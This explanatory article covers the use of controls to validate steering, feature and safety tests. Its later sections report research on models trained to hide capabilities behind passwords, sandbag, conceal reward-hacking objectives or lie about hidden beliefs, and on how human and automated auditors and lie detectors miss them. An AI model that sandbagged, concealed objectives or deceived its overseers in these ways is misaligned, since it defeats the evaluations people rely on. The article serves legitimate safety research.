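Activation steering adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations as it generates text, to see whether the behaviour appears. Ablation removes the activations' component along that direction, to see whether the behaviour disappears. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats steering as a test of whether a direction is sufficient for a behaviour, and ablation as evidence that it is necessary.

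Researchers also look for directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. They call these directions features, and usually name each after the text where it is most active.

### Random directions are a weak comparison

Strong enough steering in almost any direction changes what a model writes, so researchers compare the direction they care about with others, often random ones of the same length. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows that a random direction can be an inadequate comparison. In a Qwen model, the steering direction for a task had an effect of 0.544 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.175 for a random direction. Those two results alone would have suggested that the effect was specific to the task's direction, but three structured comparison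 directions had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. In a Llama model, the effect did appear to be specific, at 0.824 for the task's direction and at most 0.085 for the four alternatives.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) sets out a stricter comparison. It tests directions made by contrastive activation addition, a common method that uses pairs of answers, one showing the behaviour and one not. The method subtracts the second answer's activation from the first's and averages the differences over all pairs. The main direction was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with users who are wrong. The score was how strongly the model preferred the non-sycophantic answer when it had to choose between two.

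### An equal disturbance for every direction

Two directions of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore set the strength of each direction by its effect on unrelated text. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after steering:

KL = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is a token's probability without steering and *q* its probability with steering. Every direction had to produce an average divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens. For scale, turning a 50:50 choice between two words into 71:29 gives a divergence of about 0.10 with natural logarithms.

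Without such a limit, an intervention that works can seem to reverse. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) increased the strength of steering in OLMo-2-7B working as an agent. The measured response fell from 0.995 at a strength of 30 to −0.005 at 43 because the model's output had become incoherent. A curve fitted to all the points implied that the agent needed about 20 units more steering than the same model in ordinary chat, but the strengths at which the response first crossed the halfway mark implied 3.6 units less. Pinto excluded the case from his conclusions.

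Luo and colleagues compared the anti-sycophancy direction with three families of 320 directions each, all at the same disturbance:

- Directions drawn at random from all possible ones.
- Random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most.
- Directions rebuilt from the original pairs of answers after tossing a coin for each pair to decide which answer counts as showing the behaviour. These keep the pairs and the method, and are meant to lose only the concept.

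To pass, the real direction must beat each family on both the average effect over 128 prompts and the seventh-lowest effect. The second requirement catches steering that helps on average but makes some prompts worse. The direction must win all six comparisons, so one insensitive comparison is enough to fail a direction that works.

### Why 100 random directions were too few

In each comparison, the p-value depends on how many directions in the family do at least as well as the real one. If *k* out of *B* do, then

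*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

Luo and colleagues required *p* to be below 0.01 after Holm's correction. This correction multiplies the smallest of the three families' p-values by three and the next smallest by two, and leaves the largest unchanged. No corrected value can be lower than the one before it.

The test initially used 100 directions per family. The lowest possible *p*-value was therefore 1/101, or 0.0099, if none of them matched the real direction. That would just pass on its own, but the correction raises it to 3/101, or 0.0297, so the real direction could not have passed however strong it was.

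The plan then required at least 299 directions, but with 299 the smallest possible corrected value is 3/300, which is exactly 0.01, not below it. With the 320 they used, the smallest is 3/321, or 0.0093. For all three families to fall below 0.01, two must contain no direction that matches the real one, and the third may contain at most two.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering directions with three kinds of control, including one matched on KL divergence. The real directions produced an average gain of 0.124, and the controls produced almost none. The test has the same limit, since with only 20 control directions of each kind the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048, and the paper treats the comparison as descriptive rather than claiming significance.

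Drawing more directions makes smaller p-values possible, but the minimum detectable effect also depends on the number of prompts.

### A negative control that contained the effect

The anti-sycophancy direction raised the score by an average of 4.23. The last column of the table uses the cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

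| Comparison family | 95th percentile of effects | Directions that matched 4.23 | Corrected *p* | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0% |
| Mixtures of eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 7.8% |
| Rebuilt with coin tosses | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

The average effect was larger than those from the first two families, but not those from the third. All four directions that matched it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with the real direction, so they were nearly copies of it.

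The coin tosses often leave much of the concept they are meant to remove. If every pair of answers differed in exactly the same way, flipping pairs at random would give a much shorter average, but it would still point along the same line, forwards or backwards depending on whether heads or tails came up more often. When the researchers then increased its strength to reach the required disturbance, it would become a full-strength copy of the real direction or its opposite. Real pairs also differ in other ways, which reduces the overlap. Adding more pairs does not solve the problem, because the shared part and the rest shrink at the same rate.

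Luo and colleagues point out that this does not make the p-value wrong, as long as the two answers in each pair would be interchangeable if the direction carried no concept. But it limits what the comparison can establish, just as adding some enzyme to a control tube that should have none could leave the sample hardly any yellower than the control.

The low end of the effects failed against all three families, so the direction failed the full test. Steering reduced the score by 1.5 on the seventh-lowest of the 128 prompts, which means at least seven prompts got clearly worse. This result alone could not show whether the direction was unspecific or the test was too strict for anything to pass.

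### Steering a model from English to French

Luo and colleagues ran a positive control after the main test, with its rules fixed in advance. The control steers a model to continue English text in French, which anyone can confirm by reading the output. They also tested detoxification, which steers a model away from toxic language, and predicted that it would do less well than the language control in each model. They ran both tests on 512 prompts with 999 directions per family, and the second requirement used the 26th-lowest effect.

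| Model | Steering | Average effect | 26th-lowest effect | Margin | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | English to French | 12.5 | 7.17 | 39.70 | Pass |
| Qwen3-14B | Detoxification | 1.12 | −0.285 | −0.94 | Fail |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | English to French | 1.23 | 0.534 | 2.81 | Pass |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Detoxification | 2.65 | 0.611 | 0.88 | Pass |

The paper doesn't define the unit of the margin, so only its sign and its order within each model are useful. The order was as predicted. But detoxification passed in DeepSeek, where its average effect was about twice that of the language control, so it isn't the case that one kind of steering always passes and the other always fails.

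The controls show that the full test can be passed. They are weaker evidence about the failure of the anti-sycophancy direction, because the test had changed since then. It had four times as many prompts and about three times as many comparison directions. More importantly, the coin tosses were now balanced, with exactly eight of every 16 pairs flipped. Balancing cancels anything that all the pairs have in common, which is what leaked into the earlier family, so the new comparison was probably easier to beat. Luo and colleagues say that their measurements of the leak do not carry over to the balanced version without a separate analysis. Running the French direction through the original test, with 128 prompts and unbalanced coin tosses, would have been a more direct check.

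French is also an easy concept to detect, at least in Qwen. The researchers also tried graded implants, but these calibrated only the requirement on the average effect, so it is unclear how strong an effect must be to pass the full test.

All three passes are also fragile because they depend on each coin being fair, meaning that without the concept, either answer in a pair was equally likely to be the one labelled as showing the behaviour. Luo and colleagues repeated the calculation under a worst-case assumption with a parameter Γ of 1.10, and none of the three still passed. In the usual definition, this value lets the odds for each coin reach 1.10 to 1, which is a probability of 52.4% instead of 50%.

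A bias that small is plausible. In another of their data sets, 19 of 30 checks found systematic differences linked to the prompt's wording or the statement's truth. However, Qwen's language control failed despite its margin of 39.70, which suggests that the worst-case calculation is very demanding. It is a good reason not to take the p-values literally, but poor evidence that steering towards French has no specific effect.

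### Reversing the direction

If a direction represents a concept, reversing the direction should reverse its effect. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) includes this reversal among six properties that researchers should measure when they intervene inside a model.

Adding the anti-sycophancy direction changed the score by +4.23, and adding its exact opposite changed it by −3.90. The average of the two, +0.17, is the part of the effect that does not depend on the sign, and half the difference, 4.07, is the part that does. Random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average. Because a random direction is as likely as its opposite, this rise must come from disturbing the model, whichever direction is added. The anti-sycophancy direction's effect depends mostly on its sign, so most of it is not a side effect of disturbance.

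On a new set of facts, Gemma-3-27B's direction lowered the score by 0.13 when it should have raised it. The opposite direction also lowered the score, so a reversed label alone can't explain the result.

Passing the reversal test doesn't show that a direction is the only one with the effect. Comparison directions with a cosine of about 0.30 to the anti-sycophancy direction had 73% of its effect. The test also doesn't identify which concept the direction represents. In every pair used to build the direction, the answer that resisted the user began with "No" and the other with "Yes". A direction that represented only saying "no" would also pass the test, because it would raise the score and its opposite would lower the score.

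Luo and colleagues tested a related possibility, that the direction makes a model oppose the user whether or not the user is right. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt where the user states a wrong answer and one where the user is correct. Steering improved the score when the user was wrong in all four combinations of two models and two scores, so a study that tested only mistaken users would have reported four successes. In three of the four combinations, steering also lowered the score by more than the permitted 0.10 when the user was right.

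The fourth combination, Qwen on one of the scores, looked like a real correction of facts. But when three people rated the models' free-form text, steering raised Qwen's share of correct facts by only 1.6 percentage points (one fact in 64) when the user was mistaken. DeepSeek, which had failed on both scores, improved by 17.2 points and did no worse when the user was right. The model that steering appeared to correct therefore depended on the measure used, and people who want to change what a model writes should give more weight to the written answers than to the scores.

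### Sixteen empty features

Sparse autoencoder features need a different kind of control because researchers name them after the text where they are active. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, mentioned earlier for a positive control that often had the opposite effect, tests how reliable such names are. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder in each of four settings: two layers of a 160-million-parameter Pythia language model and two layers of a 410-million-parameter one. Each autoencoder learned 6,144 or 8,192 features, with 32 active at a time.

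They assigned each feature the token with the highest enrichment, which is how often a token followed when the feature was active divided by how often it appeared overall. For example, if a token makes up 0.1% of the text but 5% of the tokens that follow when a feature is active, its enrichment is 50. They accepted a feature if its token's enrichment was above 4.

The negative controls were four empty features in each setting: a random direction, a real feature with its numbers shuffled, a real feature with noise added, and a feature that was almost never active. Enrichment rejected all 16, and none scored above 1.2.

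This was an easy test because the noise had removed nearly all of the enrichment; the real features behind the noisy copies scored between 137 and 187. In an earlier run that defined enrichment differently, one noisy copy scored 69 and was accepted. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used subtler negative controls called knockoffs, artificial features that imitate the statistical relations among the real ones but have no link to the outcome. Of 512 very active features in a smaller Pythia model, 129 differed enough from their knockoffs to be selected for classifying sentiment, with a target of at most 10% false selections.

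### Removing features that had passed

Even a correct link between a feature and a word doesn't show that the model uses the feature to predict the word. To test this, the researchers took the 150 most enriched features in each setting, subtracted each one's contribution from the activations, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. With Δ*L* as the increase in prediction error, they calculated

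*S* = (Δ*L* on the feature's word − Δ*L* on other text) / standard error.

A feature passed if *S* was above 1.96 and predictions of its word got worse. Of the 600 features, 405 could be tested. Most of the others had words that were too rare in the test text, which was set aside for this step. More than a hundred of those shared one token, the "send" in "Townsend", which appeared 140 times in one article and never in the test text.

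Of the 405 accepted features, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of matched controls, which were equally active features with a different word. Enrichment is therefore evidence of what the model uses, but it is unreliable on its own.

The researchers fixed their analysis before the first run but revised it considerably after seeing the result, including the definition of the word and the method of removal. Such revisions are normally a reason for caution, but the main result hardly changed from the first run, which gave 46% for the features and 7% for the controls.

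The features that failed the removal test may still matter in a way that removal doesn't show. When the researchers activated features where they were normally silent, 100 of the 222 that had failed improved the prediction of their word. This test had no matched controls, so it is weaker evidence.

### Was the test reversed, or the control?

To find out how many real effects the removal test misses, the researchers needed positive controls, meaning directions that were certain to matter. They used the gradient of the word's logit, the model's raw score for that word before it turns scores into probabilities. The gradient is the direction in which a tiny change to the activation raises the logit fastest. A control had the wrong sign if removing it damaged the prediction of that word less than it damaged other predictions.

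| Setting | Enriched features that passed | Positive controls that passed | Positive controls with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 55% | 19% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 7% | 93% |

In the last row, ordinary features passed six times as often as the controls, which were directions chosen because they were expected to matter. In the earlier notation for reversals, *s* × *c* was negative for 93% of the controls, so either the test or the control was reversed.

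The fault was almost certainly in the control. The researchers applied the same test formula in every setting, so a sign error in it would have shown up in the other three. Also, 42% of enriched features in that layer passed the test, compared with 2% of their matched controls. If the test had been reversed, features that the model uses to predict a word would have failed it. This second argument isn't conclusive, because it assumes that at least some enriched features help to predict their words, which is part of what the study was testing. But the alternative is that many features active just before a word make the model worse at predicting it, and only in this layer.

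A sound gradient could still make a bad control in at least two ways. One is that removing a direction differs from pushing against it, because removal sets the activation's value along that direction to zero. This lowers the word's logit if the value along the gradient was +3, but raises it if the value was −3, which helps the model predict the word. Whether values are mostly positive or negative could easily differ from layer to layer.

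The other possibility is that the removal was too large. A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, but ablation removes everything along the direction, including anything the model uses for other words. Suppose the prediction error rises by 0.3 for the chosen word and 0.5 elsewhere. The intervention has made the model worse at predicting the chosen word, as intended, but the difference between the two increases still has the wrong sign.

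Looking at the values along the gradient would test the first explanation. Subtracting a small enough fixed amount, instead of removing the whole component, would avoid both problems.

### Keeping only the settings where the control worked

The researchers excluded layers with more than 10% wrong signs, which left only the two layers of the smaller model. This limit is reasonable because a control that doesn't produce its intended effect can't be used to measure a test's sensitivity.

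Leaving out two of the four settings makes the test look more sensitive. In the remaining two, 90% of the controls passed, compared with about 61% across all four. Most of the difference comes from the layer where 93% of the controls had the wrong sign, so the low pass rate there is weak evidence about the test. Layer 16 of the larger model is less clear, because about 81% of its controls had the right sign but only 55% passed. The test therefore missed roughly a third of the controls that seemed to work. Excluding this layer removes the best evidence that the test is less sensitive in the larger model.

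The choice matters less for the main finding. In the two settings with a valid control, 40% of enriched features passed, compared with 45% overall. If the test detects 90% of real effects, about 44% of the features in those settings had a real effect. The true share is probably higher, because most features should have weaker effects than a direction chosen to have the largest possible effect, so the test will miss more of them.

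The researchers judged both validity and detection by the single score mentioned earlier, *S*. A control is invalid if *S* is below zero and detected if *S* is above 1.96, so leaving out settings with many negative values is bound to raise the detection rate.

The rule alone doesn't explain the observed detection rates of 79% and 100% because, by a rough calculation, a setting could satisfy it with a rate of about 25%. Suppose that all the controls in a setting have the same true effect and that *S* varies around it with a standard deviation of 1, as a standardized score should. If exactly 10% of the signs are wrong, the true effect is 1.28 standard errors, and only about 25% of the controls will be above 1.96.

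The controls had another advantage because the researchers estimated the gradients on the test text but chose each feature's word on different text. Some controls may have passed because they fitted the test text. Estimating the gradient on one part of the text, checking the sign on a second and measuring detection on a third would remove this advantage and keep the same chance variation from affecting both the sign check and the detection result. The sign check would still depend on the score, however. To make it independent, the researchers could check directly whether removing the gradient lowers the word's logit.

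### A control that can fail only if the code is broken

Another experiment in the same study has a better pair of positive controls. It tests whether a proposed map between two models correctly matches the activations of one with those of the other. Linear CKA, a similarity score that researchers often use to compare activations, depends only on the two sets of activations, not on the map. Randomly rotating a correct map left CKA at 0.61 but lowered the share of variation that the map explained from 0.82 to −0.96 (a negative value is worse than guessing the average). A standard check, which accepted a map if either number was above 0.5, passed 12 of 20 deliberately wrong maps.

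They then tested the maps by intervention. They changed an activation in the first model, used the map to translate the change, applied the translated change to the second model and checked whether both models' outputs shifted in the same way. This test rejected all 20 wrong maps and accepted the four real ones.

The repeat of the experiment on protein models included two positive controls. One mapped a layer to itself, which can fail only if the code is broken. The other mapped a layer to the next one in the same model, a real match that the test has to find. Both passed in all three settings. A failure of the second control alone would have pointed to the map or the test's sensitivity, while a failure of both would have pointed first to the code.

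The removal test had no equivalent of the first control, but one would be easy to add. Lowering a word's logit directly, just before the model turns its scores into probabilities, must lower that word's probability and slightly raise every other word's. *S* must then be positive unless the script has its sign reversed. Running this control in the layer with 93% wrong signs would have shown whether the test was reversed, without any assumption about gradients or features.

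## Models trained to have a known hidden behaviour

Lowering a word's logit is a positive control for a test that measures a single number, but researchers have to train a known hidden behaviour into a model to check a safety test of the whole model.

AI companies test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, and for unintended objectives. A test that finds nothing is reassuring only if it could have detected a problem that was there. Researchers therefore train a model to have a hidden property, then check whether a test, or a team that doesn't know the property, can find it. They call the trained model a "model organism", by analogy with the animals that biologists study in place of people. It is the positive control, and a model without the property is the negative control.

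### Capabilities behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) asked whether further training can reveal a skill that a model has but doesn't show. They created such a model by training it to imitate a strong model's answers when a question included a password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The resulting model solves problems well only when the question includes the password.

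Supplying the password is a manipulation check, because a good score with it shows that the model still has the skill. It is also an oracle intervention, because it gives the score that a successful method should reach.

The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password, using problems they had not used to lock the model. Training on good worked answers worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Demonstrations in one subject usually unlocked the skills in other subjects too, even when each subject had its own password.

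Recovery was incomplete when the demonstrations were poor. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the score above Llama 7B's own, but often left it far below the score with the password, however many answers the researchers used. This is a concern for very capable models because people may be unable to write demonstrations as good as the best answers the model is hiding. Models with a hidden skill at explaining mistakes in code didn't fully recover even when the researchers trained them on the reference explanations, probably because the researchers had built this skill by rewarding better explanations, which works better on this task than imitating the reference ones.

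Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining mistakes. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a small model that was very bad at it and so produced few correct answers to reward. In one version, each round took 640 attempts and trained the model on the best 64. If the locked model solved one problem in 1,000 (an invented figure), just over half of the rounds would contain no correct answer, and in the remaining rounds the model would still be trained almost entirely on wrong answers.

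In these experiments, the researchers locked models after their main training. Locking them at that stage may change them only superficially. In a toy task, they also built the lock into a small model from the start, and undoing it took two to four times as much data.

### An audit without knowing what to look for

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which skill they were trying to recover, but someone auditing a new model doesn't know in advance what is hidden in it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, March 2025) tested this harder task. They trained a model to get high scores in training without doing what the scores are supposed to measure (reward hacking), and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that examined the model found the objective.

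Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The audit also included no clean models. A team could name the wrong objective, but the audit couldn't measure how often teams would report a hidden objective in a model without one.

### Two underperforming models among five

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute audit that included clean models as well as models trained to sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than they can. A red team trained five models. Three were clean, and two were sandbaggers that imitated a weaker model unless given a password. A blue team of three or four people had to find the sandbaggers. Under the rules, the red team could give any of the models odd but harmless habits that might mislead the blue team.

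To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one task, and the difference had to be significant on 100 questions. A 10-point gap is just significant if the password turns 15 wrong answers right and 5 right answers wrong, but not if those numbers are 16 and 6. A clean model could score no more than 5 points below the model the red team had made it from.

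In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 and could also train the models. The table shows the team's estimate of the probability that each model was a sandbagger. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a clean model.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
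|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling every model clean would have got three right. In the notation used earlier for graders, the team flagged half of the sandbaggers in both phases (*d* = 0.5), but it also flagged all of the clean models in the first phase (*f* = 1) and two-thirds of them in the second (*f* = 0.67), so *d* − *f* was negative both times. Without the clean models, the test would have shown only that the team caught half of the sandbaggers.

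These rates are very rough. One detection out of two is compatible with a true rate from 1% to 99%, and the red team had designed its models to be misjudged. The blue team also probably overstated its confidence, because the rules rewarded extreme estimates. In an earlier trial game, with simpler sandbaggers and clean models that had no odd habits, the blue team found one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

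Yew shows how easily expectations can cause a false alarm. It was a copy of a small model the blue team already had as a trusted reference, padded with layers that do nothing so that it looked larger. The team expected a larger model to do better, so Yew's ordinary mistakes made them suspicious.

The blue team ran its own positive control on its probes, which should give higher scores when a model is being deceptive. The team told each model to underperform and checked whether the probe's score rose. The score did not rise for Oak, so the team ignored that probe, and later analysis confirmed that it couldn't detect Oak's sandbagging. The probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on them and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

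In the second phase, training on a single correct demonstration raised Cedar's scores sharply and exposed its sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on the one task where Oak sandbagged, a set of computer-security exercises. Training Oak on other tasks had not helped, which fits a finding by Greenblatt and colleagues that demonstrations from subjects the lock doesn't cover do little to undo it. When the researchers later trained Oak on the security exercises, its score rose by about 35 points.

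Oak's password had raised its score on that task by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain was probably new learning. A password therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what a method can gain, unlike the oracle interventions in earlier sections. A large gain also doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Baobab, a clean model, gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the blue team still suspected it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to remove sandbagging by training than to detect it.

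### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. AuditBench uses an AI agent instead. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour.

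The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten predictions about its hidden behaviour. Another language model judges whether any of them is right. Over 16 runs per model, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only hold conversations. This rose to 58.0% with the most effective extra tool, in which a helper model writes many varied text fragments and the model under investigation continues them outside any conversation.

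That average combines very different results for the two ways of planting the behaviour. On models trained on documents, the investigator with this tool succeeded in 86.6% or 82.6% of runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the model not to confess. The four groups are the same size, so the average for models trained on conversations must be about 31%. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well produce similar text when asked to continue a document. The tool's high score therefore depends partly on how the researchers planted the behaviour, and the tool may do much worse on behaviour that arises in another way.

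All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms. The investigator has to make ten predictions whatever it finds, so it would also predict hidden behaviours in a model that had none. Some successes may also be lucky guesses. If the investigator predicted flattery in 30% of runs on the original Llama, then predicting it in 40% of runs on the models trained to flatter would be weak evidence that it had detected the training. Running the investigator on the original model and comparing its predictions with all 14 behaviours would show how often it guesses each one by luck.

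Some evidence suggests that tools can produce false leads. One tool uses activation steering to make the model more honest, but models steered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%.

A missed detection can also be the fault of the investigating agent rather than the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could ask models to continue plain text without help from a second model, it never did. In another case, a tool revealed internal features related to programming competitions in a model that cheats on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Anyone comparing tools should therefore record whether the agent used each tool and whether the tool's output contained the evidence.

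### Is planted behaviour like natural behaviour?

Behaviour that researchers plant may be easier to find than behaviour that arises in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes only a small, interpretable part of what a model represents. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password lock can be a simple rule, whereas a naturally hidden skill may depend on context in more complicated ways. They also trained their models specifically in the hidden skill, which may make that skill easier to recover.

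Planted behaviour can also be harder to find than behaviour that arises without deliberate training. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to work out when or how to do it. A model that came to underperform without such training might have to reason about it first, and an auditor could read that reasoning.

Sheshadri and colleagues respond to this uncertainty by planting behaviour in several ways. The investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged over all the tools. Nobody knows which group, if any, resembles a future model with a natural hidden objective, so neither figure can be used to estimate how often an audit would find such an objective. The benchmark is more useful for comparing tools, but a tool should still do well on several groups before anyone relies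 on it.

Another response is to make planted models more like ordinary ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that planting often damages a model. They examined 80 small models from an earlier project, each trained to follow a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. The models' scores for ordinary conversation averaged 86% of the original model's, and their reasoning often looked different. They then planted the same rules with a different training method, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. This repaired much of the damage.

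They also tested the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. Its success at revealing the hidden rule improved most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This suggests that damage to the models had made the tool look worse than it is, although the evidence is only a correlation.

The relationship varies between behaviours. Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer medical questions with a racial or gender bias. A similar tool uncovered more of the racial bias in models that kept more of their medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models that kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). It is also unclear how far similarity to the original model makes a planted model realistic, because the training that produces a natural hidden objective might change a model a great deal.

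Their method also makes it possible to vary the strength of the control. They mix the weights of the original model, *W₀*, with those of the trained one, *W₁*:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W₀* + *qW₁*.

In a model with an age bias, the biased answers were about as frequent at *q* = 0.8 as at full strength, but fell below the required rate at 0.6 and lower. An auditor could repeat a test at several values of *q* to find the weakest bias the test detects. Someone would have to measure the bias at each value, because the bias doesn't fall in proportion to *q*.

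The significance of a missed detection depends on the claim the test is meant to support. If an auditor claims that a test would catch a developer who deliberately hides a capability, a single confirmed miss is strong evidence against that claim. The same miss is weaker evidence that the test would miss behaviour that arises by accident, because the red team may have hidden its behaviour better than ordinary training would.

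### When the planting fails

These arguments all depend on the hidden behaviour being present, so researchers have to confirm it without relying on the test under examination. Giving the model its password is a good way to confirm a hidden capability. Researchers also need to check that clean models aren't hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues left Baobab and Maple out of the computer-security exercises because training had lowered their scores there by about 10 points, and the models might have learned to hide the ability rather than lost it.

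If a behaviour should appear only under certain conditions, researchers also have to measure how often it appears when those conditions are absent. For example, Wang and colleagues trained some models to recommend lower doses to Asian patients. A model that recommends a low dose to everyone would give the biased answer for every Asian patient without having learned a racial bias.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of their 56 models on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour, and all of them showed it more strongly than the original Llama. Some of the models also unintentionally learned to continue past their own answer and write the user's next message. This happened because, in the data for one of the two methods of training against confession, about 11% of the examples had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. An automated check found the fault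 in 2,240 of 11,060 transcripts. Such an obvious fault could distract an investigator from the planted behaviour, so the researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments.

A hidden belief is much harder to confirm than a hidden behaviour. A lie detector should flag a model that says something it believes to be false. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it automatically, and in either case it isn't lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

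Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 new models. Some act on a belief about the user's gender but deny knowing it when asked. The researchers kept only answers where the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief. They then tested whether the belief affected tasks outside the training data, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. Their models based on Qwen 3.6 27B used the intended gender in 78% of these tasks. An earlier model trained to treat the user as female still assumed a man 23% of the time.

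They tested several lie detectors on these models and on ordinary models they had instructed to lie. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate *d* and the share of honest answers the detector passes, 1 − *f*. Doubling balanced accuracy and subtracting 1 gives *d* − *f*. The last two columns show how often the detector scored a lie as more suspect than an honest answer; guessing would give 50%.

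| Detector | *d* − *f*, instructed lies | *d* − *f*, trained lies | Lie ranked higher, instructed | Lie ranked higher, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on statements of fact | 0.70 | 0.04 | 91% | 75% |
| Probe applied as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.62 | 0.30 | 87% | 75% |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.70 | 0.00 | 93% | 62% |

The probe trained on statements of fact is almost useless as measured by *d* − *f*, but it still ranks lies above honest answers 75% of the time. Much of its failure is therefore probably due to the threshold, which the researchers set using ordinary conversations.

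To test whether training caused these drops, Cooney and colleagues also gave ordinary models the gender secret as an instruction. The "did you lie?" probe did well on these models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training probably caused its drop. The other two detectors were close to chance on these models too, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie whether it comes from training or from an instruction.

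A language model that read each model's reasoning as well as its answer detected the trained lies best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, or a *d* − *f* of 0.64. But the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning, so they confirmed the control with the same evidence that this detector uses. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this bias and explain that it is hard to avoid, because showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can confirm only lies that they can already detect in some setting, so they can't use these models to measure how often a detector would miss a lie that leaves no such evidence.
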